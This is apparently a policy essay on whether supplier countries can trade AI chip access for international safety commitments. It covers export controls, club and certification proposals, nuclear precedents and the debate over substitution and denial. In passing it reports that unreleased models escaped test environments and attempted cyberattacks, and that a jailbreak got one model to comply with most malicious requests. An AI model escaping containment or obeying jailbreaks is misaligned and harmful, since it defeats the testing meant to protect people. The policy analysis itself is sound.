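# Does Dependence on a Dominant AI Supply Chain Create Leverage for International Safety Standards?

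## Who supplies the AI industry, and what leverage means

Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips at once, and they need more chips to answer users' questions. The supply chain includes chipmaking machines, chips, memory, software and rented data centres. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply most of the inputs that are hardest to replace. China, the only country besides the United States with leading AI developers, has bought or tried to buy from nearly all of them.

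Since 2022 the US government has used this position mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI think the supplier countries could also use it to promote safety, by selling only to buyers who accept practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Critics answer that buyers under pressure will build or find substitutes, and that the supplier will then lose both sales and influence. Much of this dispute depends on who supplies what and how easily a buyer could replace a supplier.

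### The suppliers, layer by layer

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines, but its share of the overall chipmaking equipment market is much smaller. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts that market at $136.2 billion and ASML's revenue at $27.5 billion, about a fifth. The rest of the top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

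Foundries use these tools to make chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. South Korea's Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC had 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives nearly the same shares for the previous quarter. Both counts include all kinds of chips, even the cheap ones in household electronics, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in the most advanced chips.

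An AI chip can work only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment firm Bernstein, using Korean export statistics, estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. That change would only move business from one Korean company to another. China's CXMT has about a tenth of the market for DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, but Counterpoint lists no Chinese firm in HBM itself.

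Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier of accelerators, the processors that do the actual calculations. Estimates of its share vary with what they count. The technology site Gizmodo gives it 90% of the market for AI graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts it at about 70% of all AI chips, including those that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power instead of sales and finds that Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the total, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Which measure is used hardly matters for national leverage, because Nvidia's largest rivals are also American. One company, TSMC, makes the custom chips of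 Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware.

The AI industry needs software both to design chips and to run models on them. Engineers design chips with electronic design automation programs, since nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025, names two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, as the main producers of these programs for advanced chips, and adds that many Chinese designers use modified older versions. To run AI models, most programmers use Nvidia's CUDA, which is written for Nvidia's own chips, so its use roughly follows theirs. Research papers offer some evidence of which chips are in use, but it is weak because companies publish little about what they run. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from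 an investment firm, counts the hardware that papers cite. Nvidia still dominates these citations, although those of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing by the hour, are at the far end of the chain. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4% and China's Alibaba 4%. None of these companies is nearly as dominant as ASML, and the figures include a lot of ordinary business computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

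### Why US leverage depends on allies

No single government has authority over all of these companies. The United States is strong in chip design, software and cloud services, but the EUV machines are Dutch, the chips come from Taiwanese factories and most of the HBM is Korean. The US government has dealt with this partly by applying its own law abroad.

The basic instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists controlled goods, software and technology by technical features such as a chip's computing power. A company that wants to ship an item abroad checks whether it is on the list and needs a licence for that destination. If so, the company applies, and BIS considers the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use before deciding. BIS also keeps an Entity List of particular buyers, including Huawei, that exporters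 need a licence to supply.

If US controls applied only to American exporters, a foreign factory could make the same product and ship it from abroad. The foreign direct product rule is meant to close this gap. It lets US controls cover an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of US technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the rule can require TSMC to get a licence from BIS before delivering it, because TSMC makes the chip with American machines. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip, and it counted chips made with US machines as US-origin. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that definition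 covers effectively every chip in the world.

BIS has to enforce its rules on companies that answer first to other governments, even though on paper the United States hardly needs anyone's agreement. Those governments also face pressure from China. In March 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with US export controls would "not be without consequences". After the United States imposed the first controls, an American official told Reuters that they would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join them.

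Allied governments mostly lack comparable legal powers. CSIS finds no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule among them, and their export law grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons. The main agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and adds items only by consensus, which can take three years. Yet allies can act alone when they want to. In June 2023 the Netherlands imposed its own licence requirement on chipmaking tools, and Japan used a 1949 law to do the same for 23 types of equipment that year. A lack of legal powers therefore explains only part of the gap, and willingness and enforcement capacity explain much of the rest.

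A safety standard would face the same difficulty, possibly in a worse form. The Dutch relied on an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A machine that makes advanced chips fits fairly easily under public security, but it is less clear that a rule about how a foreign company tests its AI models would.

### The parts of leverage

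Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by threatening to withhold something it needs, or by promising to supply it. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) starts from a simple case in which country A supplies goods to country B and threatens to stop unless B meets a demand. B gives in if complying leaves it better off than losing the goods would. That depends on how much the goods matter to B and how hard they are to get elsewhere.

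Suppose the United States offers a data-centre company in the Gulf a large shipment of Nvidia AI chips, on condition that anyone who trains a big model on them first tests whether it would help a user build a biological weapon. The testing is the demand, and the shipment is the promise. If the company refuses, it has to make do with fewer chips, or with worse ones from another seller. If Huawei could deliver something nearly as good next month, the company would lose little by refusing, and the offer would give the United States little leverage.

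A supplier that carries out a threat loses the sale, and perhaps the customer for good. If the target is China, the supplier may also face retaliation, most obviously restrictions on rare earths, metals that China has already threatened to withhold. How much a lost sale hurts depends on the market. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's figures, describes a memory market in which third-quarter revenue rose 369% from a year earlier while the volume shipped grew only about 4%, and customers compete to secure supply instead of haggling over price. A seller in that market can refuse one buyer and sell to another. Counterpoint does not expect most of the big new factories to start production until 2028, so memory sellers may keep this advantage for a while.

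A government's threat to cut off supply is weaker when the company that has to carry it out is looking for ways around it. The company loses the sales, so its interests differ from the government's. After the first US controls took effect, Nvidia released the H800, a chip very close to its best model but with slower connections between chips, which put it just inside the legal limit.

Last, the supplier needs a way to check compliance. If nobody can tell whether the Gulf company's customers ran their tests, the easiest course is to take the chips, promise the tests and skip them. The supplier can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but a safety condition usually concerns what the chips are computing, which is much harder to find out.

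The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks of finance, data and trade tend to run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) and monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The theory gives the two effects equal weight. Clayton and colleagues mention a case that fits each effect: the exclusion of Russian banks from SWIFT (the messaging system for international payments) and US pressure on the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei.

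The two effects are strongest at different layers of the AI supply chain. Suppliers of chips, tools and memory hold the strongest chokepoints and can stop future deliveries, but an ordinary chip sends no information back to its maker once it is in the customer's building. A cloud company can see who its customers are and how much computing they use for as long as they rent, but its chokepoint is weaker because buyers have more sellers to choose from.

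### Safety conditions, security conditions and denial

A supplier country may want different things from its position. The Gulf deal imagined above sets a safety condition, which is an obligation about how AI is developed, tested or deployed. A security condition aims to prevent theft, diversion or unauthorised use of chips and models. For example, the US foundry rule of January 2025 required chip factories to check unfamiliar customers much more thoroughly before filling an order, so that a banned company could not buy through a front company. The rule did not cover what an approved customer might then build.

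Denial means withholding an input to slow a rival, whatever the rival does. The October 2022 controls barred sales of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China, and no Chinese company could regain access by adopting better safety practices. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, described the aim in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up." Denial is hardly leverage by the definition above, because it contains no demand for the target to comply with. The target can only do without the input, smuggle it or build its own.

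The three aims are easy to confuse because the same export licence can serve any of them. But a buyer can agree to guard its chips without making any commitment about how it trains its models, and a country that cannot get chips has not agreed to anything. Evidence that one aim succeeded is therefore only weak evidence that the others did.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of chips above set levels of computing power and connection speed, and of the tools for making advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to the H800 and to countries from which buyers seemed likely to send chips on to China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and 140 companies to the Entity List. In January 2025 it added the foundry checks and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme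 that the Trump administration abandoned that May. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a November 2026 rule covered remote access, the use of chips through rented cloud capacity.

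## The case for trading access for safety commitments

The US chip controls of 2022 contained no demand that China could meet. Some researchers think this wastes the supplier countries' leverage. They argue that a developer that spends months testing a model for dangerous abilities may lose ground to one that skips the tests, and a government that requires the tests may lose business to one that does not. All of them might prefer that everyone test, but nobody wants to go first. Countries that together control something every developer needs could solve this problem by selling it only where common rules apply.

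Advanced AI chips look well suited to a trade of access for safety commitments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, controls because they have both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Chips also go out of date so fast that a buyer gains little by stockpiling them, so the supplier can renew its offer with each generation. Restricting these chips would leave most trade unaffected, since they make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and co-authors.

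### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies found a club that most states could join. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed spreading civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Members would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to prevent catastrophes. They would also share the benefits of AI with members that would otherwise gain little, and work together to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems.

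The members would negotiate the safety standards, and a central organisation would issue them. Each state would then write them into its own law, since O'Keefe thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to let an international body regulate them directly. The standards would most likely start with a test for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. Models that passed would be exempt from the scheme. To check compliance, experts from the central organisation would inspect members, members would review one another, and the strongest states would presumably also use their intelligence services.

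A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The reward for staying in might be cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect its share of chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave. Access to a model that the provider hosts carries less of this risk than cash, because the provider can cut off access later, while money a government has already spent can't be recovered.

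The scheme also relies on governments to police their own companies in good faith. O'Keefe admits that governments may go easy on national champions, or build frontier systems themselves for national security.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess governments and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation safety, shipping and money laundering. A founding group of states would develop standards together with national regulators. The IAIO would then judge whether each country's laws meet the standards and whether the country can enforce them. One advantage of this approach is that it helps keep companies' methods secret. International inspectors inside a leading AI company would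 learn how it builds its models, and its home government would probably not want that.

Trager and colleagues sketch the rules a certified country might have to impose. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than, say, 10^24 arithmetic operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models.

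Members could enforce the standards by refusing to export AI chips to uncertified countries and refusing to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from those countries. An engineering firm that designed its products with a model from an uncertified country might lose its customers in member states. The import ban does not depend on a chip monopoly, because even a country that made all its own chips would want to sell goods abroad. But most of the large markets would have to take part, and someone would have to work out which AI was used to make each product.

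International enforcement is usually weak because punishing a rule-breaker also hurts the state that does it, so each state hopes another will act. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its own certificate, and states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if one important market left.

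Governments would join to keep their access to markets and chips. Poorer ones could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would cost less than building a regulator from nothing. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a few major states would be enough to begin with. But certification would only make a country eligible for chips, and suppliers could still refuse for other reasons. A government deciding whether to pass expensive rules would want a firmer promise.

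The best evidence that grading works comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and lists the countries whose rules are weak. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries in compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. So states do change their laws when an outside body grades them and trade or finance is at stake, although passing a law is easier than enforcing it. They also cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain a good part of that improvement.

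### An agreement among chip suppliers

Belfield's plan follows the nuclear model more closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that material is not diverted to weapons. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with these safeguards. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to carry out inspections and a Secure Chips Agreement to bar chip exports to countries that do not comply.

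The agency would grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models. It would turn their shared methods into standards, such as a risk assessment before any very large training run. Unlike the IAIO, it would check companies and data centres directly. It might start by comparing companies' published policies with their conduct, then move on to remote monitoring and eventually visits.

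Countries outside the system could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips, but could regain access by complying. Buyers would join to keep their supply. Belfield argues that suppliers would also have a motive, because a government that has imposed safety rules on its own developers will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" where a competitor can escape such rules. The agreement could start with few members, since the five supplier countries together control the chokepoints. Belfield expects the agency would probably begin without China.

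Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which would need reports from only six companies. They would then audit suppliers at random to catch smuggling, and later require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. The earlier phases impose only security conditions, so the coalition could complete three of the four phases, and know where nearly every chip was, without obtaining any promise about how anyone tests AI. Belfield would still count this as progress, because it preserves the option of asking for more.

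Belfield's plan depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that better AI will continue to require far more computing power, and Belfield says the plan loses much of its appeal if developers find methods that need less. The second is that the supply chain will stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, which critics of conditional access dispute.

### Putting the condition in the hardware

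In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries mainly about countries that cannot train their own models and depend on foreign ones. Gomes proposes that governments let chip makers sell to more countries if they build tamper-resistant modules into their products to keep signed records of how customers use the chips.

A multilateral body modelled on the IAEA would negotiate the standards. If engineers can make the chips' modules reliable, the chips would supply much of the evidence of compliance, which regional authorities would examine. Gomes suggests housing these authorities in the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) and the South American bloc Mercosur, so that rich countries do not do all the verifying. An offender would first have to correct the problem. It would lose its certificate for repeated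 offences, and serious offences could lead to export controls and the loss of shared computing capacity. To attract poorer countries, development banks would subsidise the new chips for public services such as health and farming.

Under the opening rules, large training runs would leave a record, the most powerful models would run only as registered copies, and each chip would have to report in from time to time. These rules should be easier to accept because they don't limit what a developer may train, but they would at first give suppliers little beyond information. Suppliers would get a real safety condition only later, when the system would also certify that developers had completed safety tests before release.

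### Threatening China to get a mutual slowdown

These schemes put most pressure on countries that need foreign chips and have no frontier developers to protect. China has such developers and a government determined to support them, so offering it membership in a US-led club may not persuade it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

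China would have reason to refuse because it would stay behind if both countries slowed down equally. A government that expects advanced AI to decide economic and military power would be giving up its chance to catch up, while its rival would give up only some speed.

In the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both countries gain from mutual restraint, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by stopping alone. A leader that slows below the pace of the follower's own research gets overtaken unless it finishes first. So Washington has little reason to slow down first in the hope that Beijing follows. A credible threat to restrict chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing would make racing less attractive to China. Unlike denial, the threat would end if China agreed to slow down, and American companies would have to slow down as well.

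Whether a deal keeps China in second place depends on what it limits. Freezing each country's computing power at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling on capability would let China keep advancing until it also reached the ceiling. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a proposal with such a ceiling, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the two governments would reach agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips in the meantime. The United States would probably give up some of its lead under these terms, but China may not agree to a deal otherwise.

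Public statements from China fit the premise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China. China's foreign ministry has called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Governments and state media also say such things to improve their bargaining position, so these statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private.

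The same suspicion could make the threat ineffective. If Chinese officials believe that Washington will restrict their chips whatever they do, they gain nothing by agreeing to safety commitments. They have grounds to believe this, because the United States has controlled chip exports for four years without attaching a safety demand. It would have to show that it would ease its restrictions, or stop tightening them, after a deal.

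Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes linking safety talks to the economic contest: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." But Thorbecke's goal is more modest than a slowdown. Thorbecke wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, which two governments can probably achieve without threats. A slowdown would require much greater sacrifices from both, and China seems less likely to accept one simply because the talks went well.

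### What nuclear suppliers obtained

Most of these proposals draw on the precedent of nuclear trade. From the 1950s, the United States and other suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Checks on these promises developed slowly. Belfield recounts that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded. Today 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the agency. The suppliers eventually obtained a great deal, though the NPT was a political bargain as well as a condition of sale.

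Individual cases are more mixed. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's reactor programme, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. But it also depended on American troops for protection from the North, so the case is weaker evidence that control of nuclear supply gives leverage on its own.

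India is the standard example of such a trade failing. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. In 1974 it used plutonium made in the reactor in a nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful. The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the US Congress demanded that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, though it continued to allow inspections at its Tarapur power station. The United States stopped sending fuel for Tarapur, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

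Brazil also turned to another seller, West Germany, in 1975 for enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not provide. It accepted inspections on what it bought, but later ran a secret, uninspected programme alongside it.

In these cases, buyers accepted checks on the supplied goods more readily than checks on everything they did, and they resisted most when another supplier was available. Similarly, a country might accept conditions on a particular shipment of chips long before it accepted rules for its whole AI industry.

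Advocates of the nuclear comparison also tend to overlook that IAEA safeguards exist to stop people from diverting nuclear material to weapons, which makes them closer to a security condition than to a safety condition. The agency also publishes standards on running reactors safely, which O'Keefe takes as one model for AI standards, but these do not directly bind states. The safeguards have real force, but a rule about how to develop and test AI would resemble the weaker safety standards.

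Only some of the differences between chips and nuclear reactors or fuel help the supplier. It helps that fewer firms make the critical items and that chips go out of date sooner than power stations. But a delivered chip can keep working for years, whereas a reactor eventually stops without new fuel. An inspector also learns more from measuring uranium than from counting chips. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so refusing to sell them would hurt far more ordinary businesses. The largest difference may be political. All the nuclear powers wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the leading AI states have such a clear common interest.

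### Whether the rules would favour rich countries

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and IAEA inspections under the treaty verify only the declarations of everyone else. Belfield accepts that a chips agreement could also be criticised as unequal, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. Gomes cites estimates that the United States already has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI processors. If the countries that own the chips also write the rules, they could easily protect their own companies from competition. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO might reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, which could help persuade those states to join but would also give critics more to object to.

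Belfield replies that a Secure Chips Agreement should be compared with the existing controls, because it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. This is a good answer to China, but a weaker one to a country that can already buy chips without promising anything about safety, because the condition would only add a burden.

Such countries would need something in return. O'Keefe wants recipient states to help design the benefits from the start, but acknowledges that many people in poorer countries feel let down by what the IAEA delivered. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions. Gomes would share power as well as benefits, both through the regional authorities and by requiring several parties to approve any decision to restrict a chip remotely, so that no single government or company could do it. Without such arrangements, poorer countries would get a system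 they "can use but cannot govern".

The suppliers would probably be most persuasive if they followed the rules themselves. Chips for Peace would bind its founders to the same standards as later members, unlike the NPT, which set different rules for the nuclear powers. But JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary that supports O'Keefe's plan, says the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies heavily on voluntary commitments by companies. A foreign government could reasonably ask why it should require tests that the country selling the chips does not require at home.

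## Three opposing cases: substitution, denial and open sales

A country that supplies chips can bargain with them, withhold them or sell them without conditions. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, sorts American opinion into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the best chips, the largest data centres and the weights of the strongest models inside the United States and a small group of allies, leaving out countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of diffusion would sell American AI as widely and quickly as they could, before Chinese companies fill the same markets. Supporters of leverage would make a separate deal with each country and ask for something in return.

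Advocates of using this leverage disagree about what to ask for. O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research institute RAND, want conditions about AI itself. A buyer might have to report AI accidents, protect model weights from theft, set up a national safety institute and make data centres check their customers. Others would use the same leverage to seek votes at the United Nations, better trade terms, access for American troops or a break with Huawei. These aims compete, because a buyer will give up only so much for a shipment of chips. A government that has already removed its Huawei equipment to get chips has less reason to accept safety tests as well. Winter-Levy expected the incoming Trump administration to bargain, but mostly for economic and diplomatic gains.

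The critics' warning about substitutes is a prediction about buyers, while control and diffusion are rival policies. If the prediction is right, a supplier that bargains hard today will have less leverage in a few years.

### Substitution: pressure creates competitors

A new chipmaker needs customers as well as engineers. Before October 2022, a Chinese AI company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to try Huawei, since its programmers already knew CUDA and would have had to rewrite their software. With few customers, a domestic chipmaker earns less to spend on its next design, and fewer programmers find the faults in its software. An export ban removes the stronger competitor, so companies that would prefer Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve its next chip.

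In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to speed up their work. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to about 50% in four years.

According to Winter-Levy, supporters of diffusion cite two older examples of this pattern: British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British firms, and US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. Buyers can also turn to another country's suppliers. When Saudi Arabia had trouble buying advanced American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

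*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, puts the cost of the controls to Nvidia, ASML, Samsung and other suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, though it gives no breakdown. It warns that lost sales will shrink the research budgets that keep these firms ahead, while the pressure on Chinese developers should ease as China's own chip production grows. The essay also blames the controls for blocking international safety rules, because rules can't be global without China and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese AI organisations even to attend conferences. Yet one of its remedies is to relax controls on chips for inference (running finished models) to build confidence. This comes close to using access to bargain, except that access would be offered first.

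Buyers can also get more from the chips they have. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint forever because developers increasingly improve AI through more efficient algorithms and model designs. Its main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but thinks governments expect too much from a single input. It recommends adding other controls, such as limits on who may use frontier models through the cloud and what queries they may run, and wants allies to coordinate them. The paper therefore opposes relying on chip controls alone, but gives little support for selling chips freely.

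The AI company Anthropic, which supports the controls, disputes most of this. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that finding better algorithms also takes many chips, because it requires many experiments. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also points out that Beijing began its big chip subsidies years before the export controls, so the controls cannot be the only cause of China's chipmaking effort.

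The production figures are good evidence against the claim that substitutes have already arrived. The point about subsidies is less convincing. A state fund can pay for a chip factory, but getting a successful AI company to use the factory's chips is harder when better ones are for sale. The controls changed the customers' choices, and the fact that subsidies began earlier is little evidence of how much that mattered. Anthropic also has some evidence on this, since an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, but that executive wanted the chips and so had a reason to dismiss it.

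The captive-market argument also applies much more strongly to a ban than to a conditional offer. If Chinese or Saudi companies could buy Nvidia chips by agreeing to test their models, Huawei would win only the customers who refused. But even customers who agreed might buy some Huawei chips in case the supplier changed the terms.

Recent events give buyers reason to do so. After scrapping President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump opened the way to H200 sales with a 25% tariff, while members of Congress pushed to tighten the controls. Chatham House says these reversals make planning difficult even for close partners such as Japan and the Netherlands, and recommends that friendly countries avoid depending on AI systems they do not control. The Emirati company G42 reportedly dropped its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment, but its partner Microsoft still waited a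 long time for licences to ship the components it needed. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts how the US government caused two of the country's most capable AI models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Foreign companies that had built products on those models were not responsible for the shutdown and could not have prevented it.

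### Denial: the lead is worth more than a promise

People who favour denial usually expect AI to transform military and economic power within a few years. In a widely read 2024 memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the coming AI infrastructure to the Manhattan Project and asked whether the United States wanted it in the hands of a Middle Eastern dictatorship. On this view, a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

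This camp also argues on safety grounds that every country that gains the ability to train frontier models adds a competitor, and that developers have less time for testing when they face more competition. If a supplier sold huge clusters of chips to ten countries in return for promises to test, it might create a race that leads developers to skip those tests.

*2028* applies this reasoning to China by describing two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. American models lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, the United States leaves these gaps open and Chinese developers stay a few months behind. Anthropic expects a race that close to push companies to release models sooner and with fewer checks,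 and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

Supporters of denial doubt that Chinese developers would be careful if they caught up. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but denial alone would not change that. A careless developer that trails by 18 months will build the same dangerous model 18 months later unless something else makes it more careful.

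Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a more specific use for the lead. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country two years ahead of China could perhaps spend six months of its lead making its own systems safe. Export controls would create this margin, though Amodei acknowledged that the plan might not work.

The idea became more urgent in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development. Under its plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Democracies would then agree on common standards and speed limits, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, summarizes the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Amodei therefore asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips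 and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and want a year for safety work. They can take six months without falling behind. For the rest, they need China to slow down or their lead to grow, and selling chips to China would probably shrink the lead. If China promised safety tests in return, the United States would be giving up time it could certainly use for a promise it might be unable to check. This seems to be the best argument against selling chips to China, and it holds even if substitutes for American chips never appear.

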